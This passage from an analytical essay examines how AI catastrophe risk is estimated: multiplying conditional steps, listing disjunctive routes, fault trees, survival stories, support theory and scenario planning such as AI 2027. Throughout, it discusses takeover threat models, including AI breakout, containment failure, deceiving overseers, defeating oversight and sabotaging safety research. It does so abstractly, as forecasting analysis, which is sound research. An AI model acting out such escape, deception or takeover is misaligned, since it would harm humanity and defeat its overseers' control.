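Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. The blogger thought Trump was very likely to win the later stages if he won the early ones, whereas people could still have a good chance of surviving misaligned AI. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied that calling the estimates conditional doesn't make them conditional.

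The two 70% estimates seem the most likely to share a cause. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, alignment may be harder than we thought, and then better methods are also more likely to fail. If their chance of failure in that case were 60% rather than 30%, the risk would double to 5.2%. If the chance of failing to shut the AI down were also 60% rather than 40%, the risk would be 7.8%. Bentham's Bulldog might answer that the 70% estimate for better methods already reflects the earlier failure, and would otherwise have been 90%. We can't tell from the number alone, so the blogger would have to say what the estimate would be if ordinary training had worked, and why.

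Harms also objects to taking an "outside view" on each step, meaning a general impression of how uncertain such things are, without a detailed model of the situation. A pessimist could use the same trick by splitting the next hundred years of superintelligence into single years, each of which humanity has to survive. If 99% seems a reasonable guess for any one year, the chance of surviving all hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that everyone dies. Repeated multiplication turns a vague estimate that sounds safe for one year into an alarming one for the century, just as it turned 0.95 into 0.29 in the example of the 24 claims.

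Harms lists several dangers outside the five stages. People could misuse a superintelligent system that does what they want, one hostile system could do enormous harm even if most are safe, or humans could gradually lose influence. Bentham's Bulldog had treated misuse separately and given it 8%, about three times the 2.6% for misalignment. It is therefore wrong to quote 2.6% as the blogger's estimate of the total risk from AI.

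Bentham's Bulldog and Harms disagree less about what to do. Bentham's Bulldog considers even 2.6% an outrageous risk and thinks the world should do far more to reduce it. Harms dislikes counting a possible ban as a reason for a low estimate, because the reader may be using the estimate to decide whether to support one. Removing the first stage of Bentham's Bulldog's estimate only raises the risk from 2.6% to 2.9%. The effect is larger in Carlsmith's argument, where assuming that the systems in his first premise will exist by 2070 raises the risk from 5.1% to 7.9%.

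### Ten steps to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used the same method to forecast technology. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and they call it transformative if people can quickly and cheaply train it to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They also required it to be in use on a large scale. They multiplied ten estimates:

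| What has to happen by 2043 | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one human | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots on a large scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
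| Wars don't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities to get 0.4%, and they admit that such a method is "almost fated to produce low odds". Anticipating the usual criticisms, they say that they described the steps generally enough to cover many routes and that they conditioned their estimates. For example, they would have given chip production much less than 46% if they hadn't assumed that the earlier steps succeeded. They also thought AGI would make war and regulation more likely, so some of their conditioning lowered the result. In the EA Forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one of them agreed with a critic that AI progress, running costs and the need for factories are "massively correlated", and said that the estimates allowed for this.

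Other critics on the forum noticed a problem with the order of the steps. If cheap AGI, robots and enough chips all exist by 2043, a war can't have prevented them. So the last five steps should be nearly certain given the first five. The estimates make sense if the first five mean "this would happen if nothing interrupted it", and a footnote in the paper allows for a different order. Even without the last five steps, the product is only 1.1%, so this objection alone doesn't make transformative AGI by 2043 likely.

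Events up to December 2026 bear most directly on the algorithms step. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry, besides AI's success on FrontierMath and a Millennium Prize problem. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), forecasters slightly brought forward the date by which they expect an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to code. The 60% for this step now looks too low, although doing nearly all human work requires more than mathematics and programming.

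The evidence on learning speed is more mixed. Sanders agreed that some models learn some things faster than people do, but said that self-driving cars take much longer than teenagers to learn to drive. A critic in the same forum discussion thought this step was unnecessary, because AI would probably transform the economy well before it could learn as quickly as a human. If that is right, multiplying by the step's 40% probability makes the product two and a half times too small.

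The 16% for running costs is based on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. To run cheaply enough, AGI would therefore have to use far less computing than a brain. AI systems now do expert work in some fields on existing chips, which suggests that at least those abilities need less computing than the comparison implied. We can't infer from this what a system that could do nearly everything would cost.

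80,000 Hours lists a statement by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies, calling for an international effort to develop the tools needed to manage the speed of AI development. This new evidence makes a deliberate slowdown somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't show that one will happen. Success in mathematics is little direct evidence of progress in robots or chip factories, and a war, a pandemic or a depression could still intervene in the remaining sixteen years.

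Treating the algorithms as certain raises the total from 0.4% to 0.7%. If faster learning is certain too, it becomes 1.7%, and if low running costs are also certain, 10.4%. The remaining disagreement is then mostly about the physical economy and interruptions. But better AI might also design robots and factories, so success at the early steps should raise the later estimates too. With the first three steps certain, robots at 90% and chips at 80%, the total is 27%. Someone who updates only the steps in the news will probably still underestimate the total.

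None of these figures is an upper limit on the risk of catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves point out that an AI designing something to wipe out humanity would need to succeed only once, so the cost of the work wouldn't matter. Breakout doesn't require AI to do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour.

### Uncertainty about each step

Everyone discussed so far multiplied single estimates, one for each step. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest on AI forecasts, the health economist Bates asked what happens if we are very unsure of each estimate. His headline result is a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

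Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using steps based on Carlsmith's. A computer then picked one person's answer for the first step, another's for the second and so on, and multiplied them, repeating the process 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, while around one in twenty were 50% or higher.

Multiplying the steps often gives a low result because a high estimate for one step can't offset a low estimate for another. If one step is very unlikely, the whole scenario is too, even if every other step is certain. For example, six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10% and another rises to 100%, the average hardly changes, but the product falls to 1.3%.

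The 1.6% depends on how Bates averaged the results. The ordinary average was about 9.7%, but Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small results much more influence. This method turns each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the 5,000th root and turns the answer back into a probability. For example, the ordinary average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1, which have a geometric mean of about 0.1, or a probability of 9.1%.

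Some forecasters consider it a good way to combine several people's opinions about one question. But if the results describe worlds we might be living in, the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average. A commenter showed that 1.6% is too low on that interpretation. Bates's own figures give a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%, and those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the average.

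Bates replied that the point was the spread of risks, not any single average, because we should prepare differently for a low risk and a high one. Suppose you buy a house in an area where some houses have bad wiring. If the average fire risk is 10% a year, you might buy expensive insurance. But if you learn that houses wired by one electrician have a 50% risk and all others 1%, you should first find out who wired yours. This is a good argument for researching which kind of world we live in, but it doesn't make the present risk any lower than the average.

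Mixing different people's answers also causes the problem from the five-step example. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about others, perhaps for a good reason, and mixing separates those answers. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the ordinary average rose from 9.7% to about 17.3%. Missing answers may explain a little of the difference, but mixing seems to have removed a large part of the risk respondents saw. Bates acknowledges that the method works badly when the steps are correlated.

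The result is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When Bates left out the highest and lowest tenth of the estimates for each step, the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

A more basic objection is that Carlsmith's model is unusually conjunctive. Bates searched for published models that gave a probability for every step, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that put new numbers into it. People who think there are many separate routes to catastrophe seldom write their views down in that form, so the search was likely to miss them. Bates agreed that the model's structure needed its own study. The commenter who raised the objection expected that the same survey, run on a model with many alternative routes, would produce a far higher but equally unreliable number.

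## When does listing many routes overstate the risk?

Listing many separate routes to catastrophe can overstate the risk, whereas multiplying the probabilities of many steps can understate it. Each extra route can only raise the combined probability, so someone who slightly overestimates every route may end up with a very high total.

### Soares's fifteen requirements

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance that misaligned AI brings ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He thinks survival is unlikely because it requires many separate things to go right. People kept telling him the opposite, that catastrophe would require a long series of unlikely events.

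He lists about fifteen of them, in three groups. The first concerns the state of the world. There must be some way of using early AGI to prevent disaster, a leading organisation must know of it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way. In the second, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, which means noticing every lethal difficulty early enough and doing much of the work before they have an AGI to study. In the third, the organisation that builds AGI has to tell real solutions from fake ones, notice warning signs, stay united and keep its technology from leaking.

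Soares gives no probabilities for the separate requirements. If humanity had an 85% chance of meeting each one after meeting those before it, its chance of meeting all fifteen would be 0.85¹⁵, or about 9%, which fits his figure. If each chance were 97%, the result would be about 63%. Few people could say whether their confidence that a team will stay united is nearer 85% or 97%, but that difference changes the estimate from probable failure to probable survival.

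One critic thinks some of the requirements deserve very high probabilities. If the other requirements hold, the critic puts the chance that a workable rescue plan exists at more than 95%. The critic also thinks alignment researchers already work more or less as closely with AI developers as the list requires. Soares himself admits that some requirements can stand in for others. For example, a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team.

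A commenter noticed that the list also leaves out a way to survive, because Soares assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early misaligned AGI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, defended the assumption. He argued that evolution never selected people for scientific ability, and that in Go only about a year passed between AI's first win over a professional and the last win by a professional over the best AI. Both points make humanity's defeat more likely but not certain. If the AI had a 20% chance of failing, the figure Bentham's Bulldog used, a 91% risk would fall to 73%.

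### How competent is humanity?

Soares expected readers to accuse him of a reversed multiple-stage fallacy, because he seems to multiply the chances of successes that tend to occur together. He agrees that the successes are linked through humanity's general competence, since a world that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. Listing more problems therefore can't lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

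To see why, suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case it has a 0.98 chance of meeting each of the fifteen requirements. Otherwise it has a 0.6 chance of meeting each. The probability of survival is:

0.1 × 0.98¹⁵ + 0.9 × 0.6¹⁵ ≈ 0.074

Ignoring the link and multiplying the average chance for each requirement, 0.638, would give about 0.1% instead of the correct 7.4%. Adding ten more requirements of the same kind would lower the correct answer only to 6.0%.

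Nearly all of the chance of survival in this example comes from the 10% chance of competence, and the length of the list hardly matters. If the chance of competence were 40%, the chance of survival would be about 30%. So I think it is fair to read Soares's essay as an argument about one judgement, with the list as an illustration.

As evidence of low competence, he cites the small share of AI research that goes to alignment and the American government's response to COVID, which included banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought.

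Those are real failures, but governments and companies also manage some very demanding things. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeats Soares's argument but concedes that it isn't decisive, because NASA usually launches rockets successfully even though many things have to go right at once. NASA can learn from failed launches, though, whereas a failed attempt to control a superintelligence might be the last. The rocket example shows that a long list of requirements needn't make success unlikely, but not that AI developers will be as reliable as rocket engineers.

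### One project or many

The critic who questioned Soares's requirements also made an estimate of the risk from the first AGI project. Four things would have to be true, each probability assuming the ones before:

- the system pursues goals in a way that would give it reasons to take over if it were misaligned (35%)
- people fail to align it (25%)
- it gains access to resources in the outside world (75%)
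- it is powerful enough to take over (80%)

The product is 5.25%. The critic could imagine raising the four numbers to 65%, 85%, 85% and 95% without much new evidence, which would raise the product to 45%.

But people will probably build many AGIs, and any one of them could cause the catastrophe, so the critic puts the total risk at about 25%. If each project independently carried a 5.25% risk, the total would be 24% for five projects, 28% for six, and 93% for fifty. The critic's estimate is far below 93% because the critic expects the outcomes to be highly correlated and the risk to fall as developers gain practice and get help from aligned systems. If the first few projects go well, that is some reason to expect the fiftieth to go well too, and a calculation that treats the projects as independent ignores this.

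Small exaggerations for each route can also add up, which another writer has called a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy". Suppose there are twenty independent routes to a disaster, each with a true probability of 0.5%. The chance of at least one is about 10%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go below 2% for anything would give each route 2% and get a total of 33%. People usually just say that the case for disaster is disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a large total, without doing the calculation explicitly.

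### Turning "and" into "or"

Any list of conditions for doom is also a list of ways to avoid it. The rule, known as De Morgan's law, is that "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". If doom from the first AGI requires all four of the critic's conditions, humanity survives that project if the system has no reason to take over, or people align it, or it stays contained, or it is too weak. Counting each of these only where the earlier ones have failed gives:

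0.65 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.9475

This is exactly 1 − 0.0525. For this reason, a commenter on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* calls the title's choice a false dichotomy. Even a mixed claim can take either form, since "(A and B) or C" is equivalent to "(A or C) and (B or C)".

On the critic's list, a single success is enough to save humanity from a given project, while on Soares's list a single failure is usually enough to cause a catastrophe. De Morgan's law can reword each list but can't turn one into the other, so the disagreement is real. Someone who answered "fifty-fifty" to four independent questions would estimate the risk at 6% if the questions were the critic's kind and 94% if they were Soares's. It therefore helps to ask whether one safeguard would be enough, or one mistake would be fatal, before arguing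 about the percentages.

### A fault tree with both

Engineers often draw this kind of structure as a fault tree, a diagram with the accident at the top and its possible causes branching out below. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for an AI that improves itself until it can dominate humanity. Six conditions, joined by "and", lead to the catastrophe:

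- such self-improvement is possible
- people build an AI that can begin it
- containment fails
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on them

Several "or" branches sit below these. For example, people might build the first self-improving AI to a new design or by copying a human brain in software. Copying a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model, so there is another "and" below the "or". The risk would therefore look conjunctive at the top of the tree but might look disjunctive one level down.

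"Or" and "and" are easy to confuse, even with the diagram in hand. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's growth fail or if the barriers around the resulting superintelligence fail. Their next sentence describes an AI that grows into a superintelligence and then escapes, which requires both failures. If each failure had an independent 50% chance, the chance of containment failing would be 75% with "or" and 25% with "and".

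In two places Barrett and Baum couldn't tell whether a junction should be AND or OR, so they labelled it "AND/OR?". One of these junctions joins four safety measures that developers might build into an AI before launch, such as safe goals and goals that don't change as the AI improves. If any one measure is enough for safety, this layer of protection fails only when all four measures fail. If all four are needed, it fails when any one of them does. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, but if each measure had an independent 30% chance of failing, the layer's chance of failing would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, in the first case and 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, in the second.

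They suggest giving a probability to each version of the junction. With equal weights, the chance of failure here would be about 38%. That is a reasonable summary of the uncertainty, but a researcher would learn far more by finding out which version is true than by refining the 30%.

### Five routes at 20% each

Once we have established that several routes could each lead to catastrophe, say five with a probability of 20% each, the total risk depends on how often they occur together.

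| Relation between the routes | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- |
| No two can happen together | 100% |
| Independent | 67% |
| Partly share a cause | 38% |
| Always happen together | 20% |

If five routes to catastrophe are independent and each has a 20% probability, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Now suppose the routes share a cause. There is a one-in-five chance that institutions are careless, in which case each route independently has an 80% probability. Otherwise institutions are careful, and each route independently has a 5% probability. Each route still has an overall probability of 20%, but when one happens, others usually happen too. Each additional route therefore adds less to the probability that at least one happens, which is now about 38%.

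Therefore, when steps or routes share a cause, someone who treats them as independent will tend to underestimate the risk in a model like Carlsmith's, where every step must happen, and overestimate it in a list of alternative routes, where any one is enough.

Breakout and Drift probably share some causes. Competition could lead companies both to skip safety tests and to hand over decisions too early, and neither catastrophe is likely if AI progress stalls. But Breakout could also prevent Drift. If a system seizes control in the next few years, people won't have time to lose their influence gradually. A forecaster who gives 20% to each needs to say whether that means 20% overall or 20% if no other catastrophe happens first.

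### Why a longer list seems more probable

People's estimates also depend on how finely someone divides the same possibilities. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. They showed students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six main branches, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

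Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". One of the shorter trees left out the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students who saw it should have put 46.8% under "all other problems" to account for the missing branches, but they put only twice the original figure there and gave much of the missing share to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a starting failure of any kind less likely.

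Mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In later experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they still didn't adjust fully. An AI researcher who reads a list of three kinds of catastrophe may likewise give too little weight to a fourth.

These results don't show that long lists are better, even though the short ones made people forget real causes. In the original paper, *Fault Trees*, by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted in 2012), people also gave a branch more importance when they saw it as two separate branches, although dividing "fuel problems" in two doesn't make a car any less reliable. As with the Istanbul forecasts, we can't tell from this inconsistency which group's estimates were more accurate.

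Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of this unpacking effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event it describes. Unpacking an event into its possible forms raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. People's probabilities for an event and its alternative usually add up to 100%, but their estimates for the event's separate forms tend to add up to more than their estimate for the event as a whole. For example, someone might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, but put the chance of one caused mainly by takeover at 6%, by gradual disempowerment at 5% and by misuse at 4%, which adds up to 15%.

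In Philip Tetlock's experiments, scenario exercises pushed forecasters' probabilities for the possible outcomes above a total of 100%. A forecaster might end up with 40% for takeover, 30% for gradual disempowerment, 20% for misuse and 50% for no catastrophe, although only one of these can happen. Dividing each number by 1.4 brings the total down from 140% to 100% and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 90% to 64%. This removes the contradiction, but it assumes that the exercise inflated every estimate in the same proportion. If the forecaster spent far longer imagining catastrophes than imagining outcomes without one, 64% is probably still too high.

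Support theory also implies that listing ways to survive should make people less worried, so an optimist can use a list as easily as a pessimist can. Tversky and Koehler found a smaller effect when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask how many of 100 possible futures would include each outcome.

### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the risk by asking how humanity might avoid destruction. They count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, but not AI rule that leaves people free in their personal lives. They consider the next few thousand years, and they describe four survival stories:

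- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They see problems with all four. AI has improved quickly and attracts huge investment, which counts against a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement among competitors who each want the benefits of better AI. Competition over resources, and humanity's attempts to control AI, could bring the goals of powerful systems into conflict with ours.

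Oversight has to keep working for a very long time, so small yearly risks add up, as in Harms's example of a century of superintelligence. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would add up to 86% over 2,000 years. If the yearly risk halved every century, the total would never exceed about 18%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the hope that AI will help make AI safer, but they expect danger to outpace safety from time to time, and think those periods would eventually destroy us.

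To find the overall risk, they multiply the probability that each story fails, assuming that the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. They work out the result for several imaginary people:

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
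| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

A ninefold difference between the pessimist and the strong optimist on each story becomes a 6,561-fold difference in their estimates of the risk. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%. They put that person's estimate of the risk between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

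They conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must also see at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds to bring the risk down to 5%. They consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable, but someone far less optimistic, who gives each story a 55% chance, still gets a risk of only 4.1%. The argument makes it hard to dismiss the risk entirely, but it doesn't establish 5% as a minimum.

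Although the method starts from survival, it estimates the chance of doom by multiplying the probabilities that each survival story fails. It can therefore understate the risk for the same reasons as Carlsmith's method. For example, if alignment fails because AI systems have become very good at deceiving people, oversight will probably fail too.

### Dung's upper and lower bounds

The philosopher Leonard Dung praises the method in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, but thinks it tends to overstate the risk because people may overlook survival stories. In his example, many superhuman systems exist, and some are misaligned and beyond human control, but none can destroy humanity because the others would stop it. He compares this with our present safety from one another, because no single person can kill everyone and large groups who might want to would struggle to coordinate.

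Cappelen and colleagues had treated such a balance of power as an unusual form of oversight. Dung replies that if people think only of monitoring and off switches when they estimate the chance of oversight, their estimate leaves out the balance of power, even if the definition includes it. He doesn't think a fifth category for "any other survival story" would help, since nobody can estimate its probability without some idea of what is in it. The car experiment supports him, because the students who saw a shortened tree had a category for all other problems and put far too little in it.

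Arguments that start from catastrophe have the opposite weakness, because they can overlook routes to disaster. Dung therefore proposes using survival stories to set an upper bound on the risk and destruction stories to set a lower bound. Comparing the bounds would also test the estimates, since at least one must be wrong if the lower bound is higher than the upper bound.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the known survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk if the only mistake is to leave a story out. Suppose the four stories have true failure probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed. Their product is 52%. If people have overlooked a fifth story, which would fail 90% of the time if the others did, the true risk is 47%, so 52% is a correct upper bound.

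Now suppose the forecaster prefers moderate numbers and estimates the probabilities of the four failures at 0.75, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.7. The product is 28%, well below the true risk, so it isn't an upper bound. If the same forecaster adds up some destruction stories and gets 15%, the two results don't conflict. The estimates therefore pass Dung's test, even though the true risk is above the range from 15% to 28%.

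The lower bound can fail too. Suppose three known routes to catastrophe have true probabilities of 2%, 2% and 1%, and a fourth that nobody has thought of has 2%. If no two can happen together, the true risk is 7%. A forecaster who gives 5% to each known route gets a total of 15%, more than twice the true risk, even though they missed a route.

Dung hopes that examining more scenarios, and more concrete ones, will make the estimates more precise. New scenarios reduce the risk of leaving something out. But if support theory is right, describing more routes to destruction will tend to raise the lower estimate, and describing more ways to survive will tend to reduce the upper one. The range could then narrow without becoming more accurate. Forecasters can check for this by splitting a scenario they have already considered in two, without adding new information, and seeing whether their total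 changes.

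## What are detailed scenarios such as AI 2027 good for?

Armies and companies have written detailed scenarios since the 1950s, mostly to find out whether a plan would still work if something unexpected happened. They have done this even though detail can make a scenario more convincing while making it less probable, which seems a good reason not to write one.

### From RAND to Shell

After the Second World War, the US Department of Defense had to choose weapons that would take years to develop. Nobody knew what the world would look like when they were ready, or what the Soviet Union would build in response, as Derbyshire recounts in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*. Herman Kahn and other analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, wrote scenarios of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. The oil company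 Royal Dutch Shell began using scenarios in the late 1960s, and its planner Pierre Wack made them famous.

Shell had found its forecasting models of little use when a trend broke. Its scenarios included an oil crisis, and when the crises of the 1970s came, Shell reduced its refining capacity while its rivals still had plants suited to the old market. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenario planning, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). But one company's success is weak evidence for the method, and firms have little reason to publicize scenarios that didn't help them. Even Paul Schoemaker, one of the most cited writers on scenario planning, has called the evidence for it "anecdotal".

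Planners usually write several scenarios. In the standard method, they look for the two questions that matter most to their decision and have the most uncertain answers. They choose two extreme but plausible answers to each and write a story for each of the four combinations. For AI, the result might look like this:

| | One developer is far ahead | Several developers are close together |
| --- | --- | --- |
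| Systems do what their developers want | One company or state dominates | Drift |
| Systems pursue goals of their own | Breakout | Takeover by several systems |

These stories differ from one another much more than four versions of Breakout would. But the grid has no place for a terrorist with a biological weapon, and adding a third question would double the number of stories to eight. *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993) discusses the importance of keeping scenarios simple and manageable for the organisations that use them. That is a reason to limit how much a board of directors has to read, but it doesn't make the four chosen futures more likely than the ones left out.

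### Plausible rather than probable

Shell's planners in the 1970s chose not to assign probabilities to their scenarios. According to Derbyshire, they found that probabilities led people to focus on the numbers and discouraged them from examining unlikely futures that could do great damage. A manager who reads that a scenario has a 3% chance may ignore it, even if it would bankrupt the company.

Derbyshire finds a theory for this practice in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Shackle proposed that people judge a possible outcome by how surprised they would be if it happened, given their current view of the world. An outcome that seems perfectly possible has a potential surprise of zero, and one that seems impossible has the maximum. For each course of action, people then focus on the one gain and the one loss that most grab their attention, after allowing for how surprising each would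 be. They choose between actions by comparing these pairs.

Shackle had two objections to using probabilities instead. The first was that probabilities require repetition. We can toss a coin a thousand times and count the heads, but a government can't repeat its decision to build a new weapon, because the decision changes the circumstances in which it was made. Defenders of probability answer that a probability can express a person's degree of belief, which doesn't require repetition. Shackle's second objection, which applies to degrees of belief too, was that the probabilities of rival outcomes must add up to 1, so anyone who thinks of a new outcome has to take probability away from the old ones.

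Suppose a planner assigns probabilities of 20% to AI takeover, 30% to gradual disempowerment and 50% to no catastrophe, then thinks of a fourth outcome and gives it 10%. If the others shrink in proportion, they fall to 18%, 27% and 45%, although the planner has learned nothing about any of them. If the planner instead rates how surprising each outcome would be from 0 to 10, they can give the new one a 4 without changing the other ratings.

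The usual way to allow for overlooked outcomes is to reserve some probability for "anything else" from the start. Shackle thought this only admitted that the list was incomplete, and people tend to put too little probability in such a category, as the students with the shortened car fault trees did. Still, if only one of the four outcomes can happen, it is right to lower the probabilities of the other three after discovering that one was overlooked. The surprise scale avoids this adjustment only because it contains less information. Two outcomes can both have a potential surprise of zero even when one is ten times as probable as the other, and a planner with a limited budget would want to know about that difference.

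A long scenario can be very improbable as a whole even if no single step is surprising. This matters a great deal if readers take the scenario as a forecast, but it does no harm if a company uses it to test its plans.

### What scenarios do to people's confidence

People are often too sure of their forecasts. A manager who is 90% confident that next year's profit margin will be between 8% and 12% has probably chosen too narrow a range. Schoemaker suggests that scenarios help by offsetting this overconfidence with another bias, the conjunction fallacy. A vivid story about a price war makes a margin of 3% seem more probable than it is, so the manager widens the range to include 3%. If the original range was too narrow, the two errors partly cancel.

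In Schoemaker's experiments, MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market shares after they had used scenarios. The experiments had no control group, so thinking about the question for longer might have had the same effect. In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek that did have a control group, psychology students who read one or more scenarios instead became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts of things like world population and Chicago's murder rate. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the MBA students knew more about their subject.

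The effect also depends on whether people believe the stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* notes that when Schoemaker asked people to think of reasons for extreme outcomes, their ranges sometimes shrank because they didn't find the reasons credible. An unconvincing story about AI takeover could similarly leave its readers more certain that there won't be one. Even a convincing story may not correct overconfidence by the right amount. In Tetlock's experiments, the stories overcorrected it, and the forecasters' probabilities added up to more than 100%.

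Phadnis and colleagues tested experts instead of students, in three one-day workshops at US transport agencies. Executives, government planners and others assessed real investments in highways, railways and ports over the next thirty years. In the first two workshops, 55% and 69% of the judgements changed after the experts had considered several scenarios, but their overall confidence did not. At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, average confidence was 81.1% beforehand and 81.4% afterwards.

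The experts' opinions of particular investments did change in a predictable direction. Each expert spent the morning on one scenario, which the researchers assigned at random within each type of organisation. Among the port experts who changed their minds about an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, 63% became more favourable to it. When the group considered the investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable. Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed about 36% of their judgements, while the others changed more than 70%.

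This could be a good result if the scenario reminded people of something they had overlooked. But the scenarios were assigned at random, so which one a person received is no evidence about the next thirty years, and a different one would have pushed the same person another way. Someone who has read *AI 2027* and no other scenario is in the same position as these experts in the morning, when each had seen only one. In the afternoon they saw all the scenarios and compared notes.

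In the third workshop, experts chose between fixed projects and more flexible ways of committing money. Support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% after they had seen several scenarios. None of the workshops had a control group, so a day's discussion with knowledgeable colleagues may explain some of these changes.

### Storylines about energy and climate

Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, argued in 2008 that detailed storylines make people consider too few possibilities. Adding detail to a storyline makes most people think it is more probable, and makes it harder for them to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had based its 2000 emissions scenarios on four storylines, without giving them probabilities. Readers could easily assume that actual emissions would fall between the highest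 and lowest scenarios.

If Morgan and Keith are right, *AI 2027* may distort people's judgement. Readers who find it convincing may prepare for a Chinese theft and a biological weapon and neglect other routes to a takeover, while those who find these details far-fetched may dismiss the possibility of takeover altogether.

Theodore Shepherd and other climate scientists defended storylines in 2018, but for a different purpose. They define a storyline as a physically consistent account of a past event or a plausible future one, and they don't estimate its probability. For example, flood planners can take a past storm and work out what it would do with warmer air and a higher sea. They can also start from a town's weak point, such as its only pumping station, and work backwards to the weather that would overwhelm it. They can discover that the pumps would fail without knowing how likely the storm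 is.

This reply is compatible with the criticism, because a storyline can show what would follow from certain conditions without showing the full range of possible conditions. But climate scientists have well-tested physics to connect warmer air with heavier rain. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of which goals a given training method will produce, or of what a system with those goals would do. A story about AI can therefore raise the question of whether a company would notice its own systems sabotaging safety research, but the story's answer is only the authors' judgement.

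### How the authors wrote AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with the stated goal of "predictive accuracy". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

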